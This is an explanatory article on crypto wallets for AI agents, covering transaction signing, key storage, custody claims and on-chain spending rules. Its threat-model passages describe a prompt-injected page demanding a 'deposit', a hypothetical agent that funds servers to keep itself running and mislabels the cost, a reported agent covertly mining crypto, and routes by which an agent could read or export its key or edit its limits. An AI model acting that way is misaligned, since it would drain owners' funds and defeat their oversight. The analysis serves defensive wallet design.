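# Programmable wallets, session keys and policy engines for AI agents that hold crypto

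## How crypto wallets work and what changes when an AI agent uses one

A cryptocurrency is money that exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that no bank runs and that many computers each store in full. A crypto wallet is a program or device for using an account on that ledger. The coins stay on the ledger, not in the wallet. The wallet manages the private key, a secret number used to sign transactions from the account.

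Toolkits such as Coinbase's AgentKit now give wallets to AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on a person's behalf. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists trading, betting on prediction markets and paying websites among the uses. Owners usually limit how much an agent may spend, whom it may pay, what else it may do and for how long. How well those limits protect the owner depends on where the key is stored, which program enforces the limits and who can change them.

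### One payment of 10 USDC

A research agent buys data and computing time for its owner. It pays from an Ethereum account that holds 5,000 USDC.

USDC is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to keep equal in value to an ordinary currency. Its issuer, Circle, says it holds cash and cash-equivalent assets against all USDC and redeems each token for one US dollar. Circle issues USDC on several dozen blockchains. The mechanics described below are Ethereum's, which many of the other blockchains copy.

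The agent finds a dataset priced at 10 USDC and requests it from the seller's server. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, the blockchain to use and the address to pay. This exchange follows x402, a payment standard that Circle documents for developers. Coinbase says USDC is the most common currency for x402 payments.

An address is the public name of an account, written as "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal characters. According to *Ethereum accounts* in the Ethereum documentation, software creates an address by picking a random private key of 64 hexadecimal characters and computing a public key from it. The software then runs the public key through a hash function and uses the last 20 bytes of the result as the address. Nobody can work out the private key from the address or the public key, so the seller can publish an address without revealing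 the private key.

To pay, the agent's software writes a transaction, which is an instruction to change the ledger. For this purchase it contains roughly the following.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| from | the agent's address | names the account that pays |
| to | the address of the USDC contract | names the program to run |
| value | 0 | the amount of ether to send, here none |
| data | `transfer`, the seller's address, 10000000 | tells the program what to do |
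| nonce | 17, if the account has sent 17 transactions before | stops anyone from submitting the same transaction twice |
| gas limit and fee caps | for example 85,000 units of gas | bound the network fee |
| signature | a number computed with the private key | proves that the key holder authorised all of the above |

A USDC payment has the USDC contract's address in the "to" field and the seller's address in the data field. The USDC contract is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that runs as written whenever a transaction calls it. It keeps a list of addresses and the USDC that belongs to each. To pay someone, a wallet calls the contract's `transfer` function, which *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) specified as part of a common interface for tokens. The data field starts with four bytes that identify the function (a9059cbb), followed by the recipient and the amount. The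 amount is in millionths of a USDC, so 10 USDC appears as 10,000,000, or 989680 in hexadecimal. A spending rule that checked only the "to" field would treat every USDC payment alike, whoever received the money.

The signing software then computes a signature from the transaction and the private key. Anyone can use the signature to verify that the holder of the key behind the "from" address authorised this exact transaction, without learning the key. If someone later changes the amount or the recipient, the signature is no longer valid.

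The software sends the signed transaction to a node, one of the computers that run the network. According to the smart-contract training company Cyfrin, the node checks the signature, checks that the account has enough ether (Ethereum's own currency) for the fee, and passes the transaction to its neighbours. Every 12 seconds the protocol selects one of the participants called validators to propose the next block of transactions. When a validator includes the agent's transaction in a block, the USDC contract runs. It confirms that the agent's balance covers 10 USDC, lowers that balance to 4,990, raises the seller's by 10 and logs the transfer. The documentation page *Transactions* describes two later stages, when the block becomes "justified" and then "finalized". Once the block is finalized, the payment has settled, and undoing it would take an attack on the network costing many billions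 of dollars.

The network charges a fee for the computation, and gas is the unit in which it measures the work. The fee is the gas used times the sum of a base fee, which the protocol sets, and a tip, which the sender offers the validator. In the worked example in *Gas and fees*, a plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 gas. With a base fee of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) and a tip of 2 gwei, the sender pays

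21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei = 0.000252 ether.

The validator keeps the tip and the protocol destroys the rest. A token transfer runs more code than a plain ether transfer. Circle's *Quickstart*, a sample script for sending USDC, sets the gas limit at 85,000 or higher. At the same prices, that would allow a fee of at least 0.00102 ether, though the sender gets back whatever the transaction does not use. The agent's account therefore needs some ether as well as USDC. The network also charges for a transaction that fails while its code is running, so an agent that keeps retrying a failing payment can use up its ether without sending any USDC.

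Under x402, the agent can avoid submitting a transaction and paying the fee itself. It signs a message that authorises one transfer of 10 USDC and attaches it to a second request for the dataset. According to Fireblocks, a custody and payments company, the payer spends no gas when signing, and settlement happens on the seller's side. The agent still needs a private key to sign the message, so the key is as vulnerable as it would be if the agent submitted the transaction itself.

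### All or nothing

The network checked that the signature matched the account, the nonce was the next in order and the account had enough ether for the fee. The USDC contract checked that the account had enough USDC for the payment. Neither checked whether the dataset was fairly priced or the seller was honest, so a transaction sending all 5,000 USDC to a stranger would pass the same checks.

This is the case for an externally owned account, which is controlled by one private key and has no spending rules of its own. Circle's sample script shows how such an account works. The private key is stored in a text file beside the code, which is for testing only, and Circle warns developers to use proper key management in production. The script compares the amount with the balance and then sends the payment. In the sample run, the account holds 250 test USDC and the script transfers 1, but changing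 that 1 to 250 would empty the account.

The key can also authorize another address to withdraw tokens from the account later. The ERC-20 interface's `approve` function lets that address make any number of withdrawals, up to a set total. A single signature approving 5,000 USDC doesn't change the balance immediately, but it allows the address to withdraw up to that amount from then on.

Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts private keys with the credentials used in ordinary software. A company that runs a web service can issue a customer a credential for a few functions and withdraw it later. A private key is a "bearer asset", meaning that whoever holds it has full authority to use it, and no issuer can provide a narrower version. An owner who gives the key to an agent keeps a copy, so both can spend all the funds it controls. Marino and Juels point out that a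 bank can often reverse a transfer to the wrong recipient, whereas a blockchain has no equivalent step, although the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze tokens at an address.

Ethereum's Pectra upgrade introduced a type of transaction that attaches contract code to a plain account, and this code can impose rules on other keys. The rules do not bind the account's original private key, which can still replace or clear the code with a new authorisation. Smart-contract accounts solve this problem more thoroughly because they have no private key and are controlled only by their code.

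### An agent at the keyboard

People have managed the risk of all-or-nothing keys since Bitcoin began, mostly by hiding them well and rarely using them. An AI agent uses its key often and decides when to use it.

Here, an agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). The model produces text, and some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a payment function. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. The loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or the loop stops for some other reason.

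The model never signs anything itself. It outputs a request, such as a payment of 10 USDC to a given address, and ordinary software builds the transaction and signs it with the key. Software can check the request before signing, and most protections in agent wallets sit either at that step or in the account's own code. If the harness signs every request, or if the model has a tool that can read the key file, the model's output controls the whole balance without any check.

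The obvious check is to have a person confirm each payment, which works well enough for a few large ones. But at 10 USDC per purchase, the research agent's budget covers 500 purchases, some of them in the middle of the night. An owner who has to inspect 500 requests still does much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

An owner asked to approve an agent's transactions would probably not inspect them for long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. In August 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see. The company concedes that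 most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, and it was arguing for a product with fewer prompts. But Willison, who is not selling such a product, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real". People may look harder at a request for money than at a programming command, but they also have less information to check. A transaction's data field is a string of hexadecimal. Newer wallets can translate it into a sentence such as "Send 10 USDC to 0x4f67…", but that does not tell the owner who controls the address.

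Anthropic interprets the same usage data more hopefully. Experienced users approve less but interrupt more, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for newcomers, which suggests that they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is sensible for a coding agent whose edits can be undone, but it works badly for payments. An owner who notices a bad transfer a minute after the agent signed it is probably several blocks too late to stop it. Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of the agent actions in its wider sample to be irreversible, but every payment an agent makes from a wallet is. Payments therefore have to be checked before the agent signs them, and for most payments software has to do the checking.

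### Four powers in one key

A company payment card divides authority among several parties. The employee carries the card, the bank's computers accept or decline each purchase, and the finance department sets the limit. Either the finance department or the bank can cancel the card. With a plain crypto account, whoever holds the private key, a single number, has all of this authority.

Whoever holds a key can produce signatures with it. Deciding what the key may sign is a separate job, which involves checking each proposed transaction against a rule and refusing those that break it. On a plain account the holder does both, because the network accepts any valid signature and any rule exists only in the holder's own software.

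Changing the rules is a separate power that is easy to overlook. Suppose the research agent has a limit of 50 USDC a day, set in a file that the agent can edit. The limit then holds only as long as the agent leaves the file alone. To constrain the agent reliably, the limit must be one that only an authority the agent lacks can raise.

The last power is stopping the agent. The owner of a plain account cannot cancel its private key, which will produce valid signatures for as long as the account exists. An owner who suspects the agent can shut down the program, but this protects the money only if the program runs on a machine the owner controls and no copy of the key exists elsewhere. Otherwise the owner must move the money to a new address before the agent, or anyone else who has the key, moves it. Both transactions would be valid, so the money goes wherever the first one to enter a block sends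 it.

An agent must be able to use a key to pay for anything, but it doesn't need to write its own rules or block its own shutdown. Agent wallets differ mainly in how far they separate these three powers and who holds each one.

### An agent that errs, one that is manipulated, one that is misaligned

Wallet limits that work against one kind of failure may be useless against another. Marino and Juels divide the harm AI can do into error, misuse and misalignment. For wallets, it helps to narrow misuse to outsiders who turn the agent against its owner, because an owner who uses an agent to defraud others is unlikely to restrain it with spending limits.

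An erring agent acts for its owner but makes a mistake. For example, the research agent reads "10.00" on an invoice as 1000 and sends a hundred times the price. Marino and Juels cite Lobstar Wilde, an agent that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000.

A manipulated agent acts for an outsider because of text or data the outsider supplied. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a web page offering a dataset might also tell visiting agents to send a "refundable deposit" of 2,000 USDC to the attacker's address. If the agent pays, the attacker gets the money without seeing the private key.

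A misaligned agent pursues aims that its owner does not share, without outside prompting. The research agent spends part of the 5,000 USDC on servers to keep a copy of itself running after the project ends, and records the expense as computing time. The nearest real case that Marino and Juels mention is an agent under development at Alibaba that opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. That agent took computing power and did not spend from an owner's wallet, so the case is a weaker precedent than those for the other two kinds of agent.

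Transfers by mistaken, manipulated and misaligned agents can look identical on the blockchain. A transfer of 10 USDC to the wrong address has the same fields whether the agent misread the address, obeyed a malicious page or chose the address for its own purposes. The cases differ in how hard anyone tries to get around the wallet's limits. A mistaken agent isn't trying to, so even a crude cap on amounts will catch its larger mistakes. When an agent is manipulated, the attacker is the one trying, and can test many pages and wordings but has to work through what the agent reads. A misaligned agent would itself look for ways around the limits, perhaps using the settings file, the payment history and what it knows of the owner's habits.

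## Wallet toolkits for AI agents and where the private key is kept

The most direct way to get around a wallet's limits is to copy the private key, because anyone with a copy can sign transactions on another computer, where the owner's checks do not run. Developers of agent wallets therefore try to let the model request payments without reading the key.

AI agents make blockchain transactions through a toolkit, a software package that gives the model a few commands and turns each one into a transaction. Some toolkits keep the private key in the agent's own program, and others keep it in an encrypted file on the same machine. Commercial providers usually keep it on their own servers, either inside a protected part of a processor or split into pieces. Where the key is kept affects who can steal it, who can refuse a payment and what happens to the money if a company shuts down.

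### From a request to a signed payment

Suppose the research agent has a Coinbase Agentic Wallet, launched in February 2026, and needs to pay a seller 10 USDC. Coinbase supplies "skills", which are instruction files that describe the available wallet commands. Using the format in Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the model writes `npx awal send 10` followed by the seller's address, and the harness runs the command. The model chooses the recipient, amount and timing based on what it has read, so if a malicious page supplied the address, only a later step can stop the payment.

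The toolkit then builds the transaction. The model writes none of its fields, which rules out some mistakes, such as confusing 10 USDC with 10 millionths of a USDC. Other toolkits give the model more freedom. The payments company MoonPay released one of these, the Open Wallet Standard, in March 2026. Its developer overview, *OWS*, lists a command that signs any transaction the caller supplies in hexadecimal. A model with that command can write every field itself, including an `approve` call that lets a stranger withdraw tokens later.

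Next, the request goes to a signer outside the model. According to Coinbase's *Security* documentation, Coinbase's server checks the credential attached to the request and passes the request to a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor that runs code and holds keys where the rest of the machine can't reach them. Code in the enclave verifies the credential's signature, decrypts the private key, signs the transaction and returns the result. Coinbase says it enforces the owner's spending caps before any transaction and blocks transfers to addresses on the US sanctions list before they reach the blockchain.

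The signed transaction then goes to the network, which settles it like any other. The model can no longer alter it and receives only the outcome, such as a confirmation or an error message. An agent that gets a refusal can still try a smaller amount or a different address.

*Architecture*, by the wallet company MetaMask, describes the server version of the company's agent wallet. The toolkit submits a transaction request and receives a tracking number. The wallet service may simulate the transaction, scan it for known scams and compare it with the owner's rules. If the service flags the transaction, the job pauses before signing until the owner approves or rejects it.

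### The credential the agent holds instead

An agent that cannot read the private key must still prove that it may request signatures. In MetaMask's reference design for server wallets, the agent has its own key, which identifies it, while a separate account key controls the funds. Someone who steals the agent's key can only request payments from the signer, which still applies its rules. The provider can also cancel a credential, which nobody can do with a private key.

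This protection is only as good as the login that issues the credential. A user signs in to Coinbase's Agentic Wallet with an email address and a six-digit code. Coinbase tells the agent, in the *authenticate-wallet* instruction file, that it can authenticate the wallet itself if it has access to email. Circle, whose Agent Wallets also use emailed codes, warns that an agent with access to the user's inbox can log in and perform every wallet operation.

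Many people want an assistant that reads their email, but this access weakens human approval. A MetaMask user who signs in by Google or email receives approval requests as emailed links, which an agent with access to the inbox could presumably open. Users who sign in with a QR code get the requests on their phone, which the agent is less likely to control.

### Keys in the agent's own program

Early agent frameworks mostly left key storage to the developer. According to Ledger Insights, developers wrote private keys into program code, configuration files or environment variables (settings the operating system passes to a program). From there a key can end up in a log file or in the model's context window, the text the model reads. An attacker can then manipulate the agent into revealing the key, and empty the account without using the agent again.

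Developers put up with this partly because it was quick. Coinbase's *Wallet Types* compared two versions of an older Coinbase wallet. Setup took a few seconds when the developer stored the key and ten minutes when the key was split with Coinbase. Coinbase's AgentKit also belongs to this earlier generation. It let developers connect a wallet while building an agent (Lourdesamy, *Coinbase Launches ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Payments*), so the key's location depended on the wallet they connected. In 2025 Coinbase added Payments MCP, a tool that gives agents access to wallets and stablecoin payments (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*). Agentic Wallets followed as a ready-made wallet for any existing agent.

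MetaMask still offers the older arrangement, in which users supply their own seed phrase, a list of words from which software can derive all of a wallet's private keys. It tells users to put the phrase in an environment variable and makes encrypting the stored copy optional. An agent that can run commands on that machine can probably read the variable. However, users don't need MetaMask's servers to sign and can use the same phrase in other wallet software.

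### An encrypted file on the same machine

MoonPay designed the Open Wallet Standard to keep keys local without leaving them in plain text. MoonPay (2026) names more than 15 contributing organisations, including PayPal, Circle and the Ethereum Foundation, and says agents can pay "without ever exposing a private key". The software encrypts the wallet's secret and saves it in a folder on the agent's machine. When the agent asks for a signature, the software checks the request, decrypts the key, signs, wipes the key from memory and returns only the signature to the agent.

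Genfinity's *MoonPay Launches OWS, the Open Wallet Standard for AI Agents* (2026) reported that this signing happens in an isolated process, a separate program whose memory the agent's program cannot normally read. But the project's own documentation labels the signing code "in-process" in a diagram and lists key isolation as optional guidance. According to the Open Wallet Standard's *ows-lib 1.4.2*, a later version, the Python and Node.js packages still embed the signing code in the program that calls it. Genfinity also quotes the specification's statement that compromised process memory is "not fully mitigated".

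The way the software gives an agent access has a more direct weakness. The owner unlocks the wallet with a passphrase, and the software generates a random token for the agent, encrypts a second copy of the wallet's secret under a key derived from that token, and saves the copy in a file. According to the Open Wallet Standard's *key_ops.rs*, a source file from April 2026, the software checks the token's expiry date and the owner's rules before it decrypts the copy.

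But the token is enough to decrypt the file. One of the project's own tests uses a token to decrypt the saved file without checking any rules, and recovers the wallet's twelve-word phrase. The signing code runs inside the agent's program and has to read that file. A model that can write and run code on the machine, as programming agents do, could therefore recover the phrase and spend without limits, although one that can only call the signing function could not. The same version set the day's spending total to zero as a placeholder, so a daily cap that relied on it would never have triggered.

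Running the signer as a separate program helps, but sometimes only a little. The wallet kit WDK has a background signer that accepts connections only from the operating-system user who owns it. If the agent runs under the owner's account, the operating system treats it as that user, so the signer accepts its connections too. According to WDK's own warning, its tool also accepts an empty passphrase, in which case the encryption gives no protection against anyone who obtains the file. The owner can separate the agent from the key more firmly by running the signer under another user account or keeping the key on a hardware device. The Open Wallet Standard supports devices made by Ledger, but if the owner has to approve each payment on the device, the agent can't buy data overnight while the owner is asleep.

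A local vault suits an owner who can secure a machine and doesn't want a company to be able to refuse payments. The owner has to back up the key, since MoonPay has no copy and cannot replace it.

### A provider's enclave

Coinbase keeps keys off the agent's machine. Its enclaves run on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Coinbase says they have no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no way for an administrator to log in. Since an enclave cannot save anything, Coinbase has to store the encrypted keys elsewhere and send them to the enclave for each signature.

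Providers differ in how they protect those stored keys. According to AWS, Coinbase's enclave encrypts sensitive data with keys from Amazon's key management service. AWS writes in a separate article that Turnkey, another wallet provider, instead uses a master secret that exists only within the enclave. Privy splits each key into two encrypted shares and says the full key exists only inside an enclave.

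An agent using such a wallet has no private key in its files or memory to leak. A thief who breaks into the provider's ordinary servers finds only encrypted keys. However, the provider writes the code that runs in the enclave, and that code will sign anything that meets its conditions. A faulty or malicious update could therefore move funds without revealing any keys.

Outsiders can check the code in the enclave through remote attestation, if the provider lets them. The hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the program, and anyone can compare it with the hash of code that auditors have inspected. Polygon, a blockchain project that also offers enclave wallets, says it publishes this hash and includes an attestation with every response. Coinbase's security documentation describes the isolation but no such check, so its users have to trust the provider more.

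With enclaves, users don't have to store a key themselves, and forgetting a password does not necessarily mean losing the money. A developer who loses the Wallet Secret, the credential that authorises a server's requests to Coinbase, can delete it and create another on Coinbase's website. Coinbase can also refuse a payment after the agent has gone wrong, whereas a file on the owner's laptop will block one only if the agent cannot bypass the file. But an outage or an account closure at Coinbase can leave the agent unable to pay.

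### A key in several shares

Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several computers produce a signature together without any of them having the whole private key. In 2-of-2 MPC, there are two key shares, and signing requires both.

A simple scheme splits the private key *d* into two numbers that add up to it, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime *n*:

d = d₁ + d₂ (mod n).

With *n* = 23 and a key *d* = 5, the shares could be 20 and 8, because they add up to 28, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 23. Someone who has only the share 20 learns nothing about the key, since the other share could be any number from 0 to 22. Real keys use an *n* of about 77 digits. Each computer picks its own share at random, so the whole key never exists in one place.

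To sign, the computers have to produce the number that an ordinary Ethereum signature contains,

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) (mod n),

where *z* is a hash of the transaction, *k* is a random number for one use only, and *r* is a public number computed from *k*. The term *r·d* is easy to divide, because it equals *r·d₁* + *r·d₂* and each computer can work out its own part. The random number *k* is harder, since anyone who learned it could solve the equation for *d*. The computers therefore share *k* as well, and exchange encrypted messages to multiply their shares without revealing them. The blockchain receives a normal signature and applies its normal check.

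Privy also splits the key, but unlike in MPC, its two shares are combined inside an enclave. With MPC, no machine ever has the complete key, so an attacker who breaks into one machine does not get the key.

Splitting a key into shares is a real advantage only if different parties run the machines that hold them. Coinbase's older 2-of-2 wallets gave one share to Coinbase and one to the developer. Circle's Agent Wallets, launched in May 2026, also use 2-of-2 MPC, and Circle says it "cannot unilaterally move funds" without the user. But Circle's table of key locations lists this wallet type's keys on "Circle-hosted MPC nodes", where the user controls them through a credential. By that description, Circle's systems hold the shares, and the user is protected only if those systems don't use the user's share without the credential.

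MPC also does not protect against a stolen login. Coinbase told developers that it did not safeguard their access credentials, so a thief who had them could still get signatures made with both shares. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced a wallet built on enclaves. *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* (Cohler, Nickerson and Kim, 2025) recommended it for agents because developers could create wallets, sign and set rules without handling keys.

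### The main products

The key locations and limits below are what each company says about its own product.

| Product | Launch | Where the key is | Limits the owner can set | Who can refuse to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase AgentKit | before 2026 | depends on the wallet the developer connects | depend on that wallet | whoever runs that wallet's signer |
| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | February 2026 | Coinbase's enclave | caps per session and per transaction | Coinbase |
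| Open Wallet Standard | March 2026 | encrypted file on the agent's machine | permitted blockchains, expiry date, the owner's own checking program | software on that machine |
| Circle Agent Wallets | May 2026 | shares on Circle's MPC servers | caps by period, lists of allowed or blocked addresses | Circle |
| MetaMask Agent Wallet | June 2026, early access | MetaMask's enclave, or the user's own seed phrase | 24-hour cap and lists of allowed networks and addresses, for the enclave version only | MetaMask for the enclave version, otherwise local software |
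| Cloudflare Wallets | announced August 2026 | not announced | planned: allowance, list of allowed payees, largest transaction | not announced |

Only some of these limits apply by default. Circle limits an agent wallet's transfers to 100 USDC a month unless the owner sets a different limit. Its caps cover USDC and the euro token EURC, although the wallet can also hold other tokens. MetaMask's recommended "Guard" mode requires the owner's approval for transactions outside the limits. Its "Beast" mode drops the cap and the lists and asks for approval only when a transaction looks malicious or involves a risky contract.

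MetaMask announced its Agent Wallet on 8 June 2026, and The Block's *MetaMask debuts Agent Wallet giving AI bots self-custody access to Ethereum* (2026) reported that general release would follow in the summer. Evercode Lab, which sells wallet software, says general release came on 6 August. MetaMask advertises cover of up to $10,000 for losses on transactions it had judged safe, subject to its terms.

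Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, had not launched its wallets by late August. According to its documentation, customers could reserve a name on 19 August but not yet "send, receive, or hold funds", and Cloudflare still offered only reservations on 27 August. Cloudflare plans to let a person fund an account wallet and give each agent a virtual wallet with its own limit. The money would arrive by bank transfer and be converted to stablecoins, according to Fortune (2026). Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* doesn't name the company that will hold the stablecoins.

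It is hard to tell how many people use these toolkits. Genfinity reports that AI agents held 340,000 wallets in early 2026 but names no source. More data exists on x402, which many of these wallets support. Blockchain.News' *Circle Unveils Agent Stack for Machine-Driven Transactions* reports Circle's figure of $24.24 million in x402 volume for the 30 days to 29 April 2026. But The Defiant notes that one tracker's x402 totals include tests and repeated calls to the same services, and that narrower counts are lower. Payment totals are also a poor guide to the number of wallets, since one agent can make thousands of purchases.

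### Custodial or self-custodial

Coinbase calls the Agentic Wallet a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent" in its documentation, and also says that private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. MetaMask likewise says it manages the keys while the user retains self-custody. Readers can assess such labels more easily by asking whether the provider can move the funds alone, and whether the user can move them if the provider refuses or disappears.

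Coinbase's *Custodial Wallets*, a separate product for businesses, are openly custodial, and customers need Coinbase's cooperation to withdraw their assets. The Open Wallet Standard is clearly self-custodial. MoonPay has no key and cannot move the funds, while an owner who has the recovery phrase can move them even if MoonPay closes.

With enclave wallets, it is harder to tell whether the provider can take the user's money. Coinbase says that neither it nor AWS can reach the keys, and that the enclave signs only after verifying the user's credential. If both claims hold, Coinbase cannot simply take the money. But Coinbase also lets users replace lost credentials, so its systems have some way to attach a new credential to an existing wallet. Whether an insider could misuse that process depends on code and approval procedures that users can't see, so users can't rule it out, even though the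 wallet is designed to prevent it.

The answer to the second question depends on whether the user has exported the key. Coinbase's *Import & Export* describes how an end user can display the key in a protected browser frame and how a developer can retrieve it using an access credential with export permission. These instructions cover Coinbase's enclave wallets in general and do not name Agentic Wallets. According to a news item on Binance, Coinbase calls Agentic Wallets self-custodial because users can export their keys. Coinbase's listed skills for the agent include sending and trading but not exporting.

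A user who has exported the key can sign elsewhere and send the transaction through any Ethereum node. Otherwise, the user needs Coinbase's enclave to sign, and it may be offline or reject the request. By the second question, an enclave wallet is therefore custodial until the user exports the key and self-custodial afterwards. The user has to export it while the provider is still cooperating, and most people probably won't think of doing so until something has gone wrong.

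Providers also differ on whether users can export their keys. MetaMask says users of its server wallet can export their recovery phrase "when supported by your account". Circle's overview of Agent Wallets doesn't mention export. Polygon says its enclave wallets have a recovery procedure that works without the operator. If it does, users could recover their money after a shutdown even if they hadn't exported anything beforehand.

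An agent can also use the same export function to get around its limits. If a developer gives it a Coinbase credential with export permission, the agent can retrieve the private key and sign payments that never pass through Coinbase. Coinbase makes export a separate permission, so the owner can grant it only to a credential that the agent can't access. Saving the exported key on the agent's machine would still undo the benefit of the enclave.

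For a research agent with a 5,000 USDC budget, a provider's enclave is probably safer than a file on the machine where the agent runs code, because the owner is more likely to leave a key exposed than Coinbase is to shut down that month. Holding the key oneself is probably safer for someone who keeps most of their savings in the wallet, or whose payments a provider might want to block. That owner can keep the savings in a wallet the agent never uses and send the agent only what it needs for the next few days. Papper makes a similar point about Cloudflare's virtual wallets, saying that people worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000. A small balance also limits what the owner can lose if the provider fails.

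## Smart-contract accounts: authorisation rules that run on the blockchain

A limit in a provider's signer or a local file stops working once someone copies the private key. A smart-contract account enforces the limit on the blockchain instead. The account is a program with its own address. It can hold USDC, but no private key belongs to the address, and money leaves only when the program's code allows it. The code might accept the owner's key for everything and the agent's key only for payments of up to 50 USDC a day. A thief who copied the agent's key would still be bound by that limit.

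An owner could set a cruder cap on a plain account with ERC-20's `approve`, which would let the agent's address withdraw up to a fixed total. *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), contrasts such allowances, which fix an amount and a spender, with rules in the account's own code, which can also depend on past spending and how fast the agent is paying.

On Ethereum, a contract can't start a transaction because only an account with a private key can. People who kept their money in a contract therefore used to need a second, plain account to sign transactions and pay fees. ERC-4337, a standard for smart-contract accounts, removes that need by letting outsiders submit the account's requests in exchange for a fee.

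### From a signed request to a payment

Suppose the research agent's 5,000 USDC is now in a smart-contract account, and the agent tries to buy the 10 USDC dataset. Its software writes a UserOperation, a signed request that specifies what the account should do. The main fields of a UserOperation are:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sender | the smart-contract account's address | names the account that must approve the request |
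| nonce | a queue number and a position in that queue | stops anyone from submitting the request twice |
| callData | call the USDC contract: `transfer`, the seller's address, 10000000 | tells the account what to do |
| gas limits and fee caps | separate limits for checking the request and carrying it out | bound the fee |
| paymaster | empty, or a contract's address | names another payer for the fee |
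| signature | data that the account's own code checks | shows who authorised the request |

The callData field has one instruction inside another. The outer one is for the account to call the USDC contract, and the inner one is for the USDC contract to pay the seller. One operation can also contain several calls. Enforcing a rule about payees therefore requires unpacking every call and reading the recipient inside it.

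The software sends the operation to a bundler, a service that combines operations from many accounts into one ordinary transaction and submits it. The bundler pays the network's fee in ether and relies on the accounts to repay it, so it first runs each operation's checks on its own computer. It repeats these checks when it assembles the bundle, then tests the whole bundle.

The transaction calls the EntryPoint, a contract that many accounts share. The EntryPoint goes through the bundle twice. On the first pass, it calculates the highest fee each operation could incur and calls the account's validation function, `validateUserOp`. This function must confirm that the call comes from the EntryPoint, check the signature and pay any part of the fee that the account hasn't already deposited. The signature covers the whole operation, the blockchain's identifier and the EntryPoint's address, so a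 bundler can't change the amount or reuse the signature on another chain.

Each smart-contract account has a function that defines what counts as a valid signature. MetaMask's smart accounts, for example, can accept a passkey or require several people to sign. The same function can also accept a session key, which is a second key with limited powers, and reject an operation that exceeds those powers.

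On the second pass, the EntryPoint sends each account its callData. The agent's account calls the USDC contract, which moves 10 USDC to the seller. The EntryPoint then refunds the unused part of the fee, minus a penalty if the operation reserved far more gas than it needed. An operation that reserved 100,000 gas for execution and used 50,000 would be charged a penalty of 5,000 gas, a tenth of what it left unused. The EntryPoint pays the collected fees to the bundler.

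A paymaster is a contract that pays the fee for the account, from ether it has deposited with the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls the paymaster on the first pass to check whether it will pay. A company can run a paymaster to cover its users' fees, or to collect the fee from them in USDC, so the agent's account never needs ether.

### Refusals before and after the fee

The bundler usually detects a validation failure when it tests the operation on its own computer. It then drops the operation, so nothing reaches the blockchain and the account pays nothing. An operation that passes these tests can still fail validation on the blockchain, in which case the EntryPoint skips it or cancels the whole bundle. Bundlers test so often because they pay the transaction fee even when a bundle fails.

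A failure in the second pass costs the owner more, because the account or its paymaster still owes the fee even though the payment doesn't happen. According to Trail of Bits' *Six mistakes in ERC-4337 smart accounts* (2026), which draws on the security firm's audits of dozens of accounts, developers shouldn't rely on a late cancellation for safety. The firm's auditors also found paymasters that paid fees from a shared pool and tried to charge each user afterwards. A user could withdraw their money while the operation was running, leaving the pool to cover the fee.

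Validation and execution are separate passes so that a bundler can check that it will be paid before it executes an operation. For a plain account, this requires checking only a signature, a nonce and a balance, but a smart-contract account can run any code its developer likes. If a bundler had to run an entire operation to find out whether it would be paid, an attacker could send thousands of operations that compute for a long time and then fail without paying. Instead, the bundler runs a short validation, limited to 500,000 gas, after which the fee is secure whatever happens in execution.

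### What validation may read

This arrangement works only if an operation that was valid when the bundler checked it is still valid when it reaches a block. Ethereum's *ERC-7562* therefore restricts what validation code may read. An account may use its own storage and read entries that other contracts store under its address, such as its balance in a simple token contract. Ordinary accounts may not read the current time, the block number, ether balances or the storage of unrelated contracts.

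The reason is that one change to shared data could invalidate many operations at once. Changing a stored value costs at least 5,000 gas. If each change can invalidate only one operation, an attacker must spend 2,000 × 5,000 = 10 million gas to invalidate 2,000 of them. If all 2,000 depended on the same stored value, 5,000 gas would be enough.

These restrictions affect which spending rules an account can enforce before it owes a fee. An account can enforce a cap of 50 USDC without outside information, but a cap of $50 on payments in ether requires the price of ether. Accounts usually get this from a price feed, a contract where a service publishes exchange rates, but ordinary accounts can't read that contract during validation. The developer can set the cap in ether instead, or check the price during execution, where these restrictions don't apply but each refusal costs a fee.

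Past spending is easier, because the account can keep a running total in its own storage. It can't read the current time to decide when a new day begins, but it can return with its approval a time range outside which the operation is invalid. For a daily cap, the operation could include its date. The account would add the payment to that day's total and return the start and end of the day as the range.

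Because all the operations in a bundle are validated before any are executed, an account that updates its spending total only during execution can let an agent exceed its limit. Suppose the agent has spent 30 USDC of its 50 USDC daily limit and signs two more payments of 15. Both are checked against a total of 30, so both pass, and the agent ends up spending 60. Bundlers normally include only one operation per account in a bundle, but they do this to protect themselves, and anyone with the agent's key could submit their own bundle. To enforce the limit, the account has to add each payment to the total during validation or check the total again during execution. Updating during validation also counts payments that later fail, so a few failures could use up the agent's allowance for the day.

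### Validators, executors and hooks

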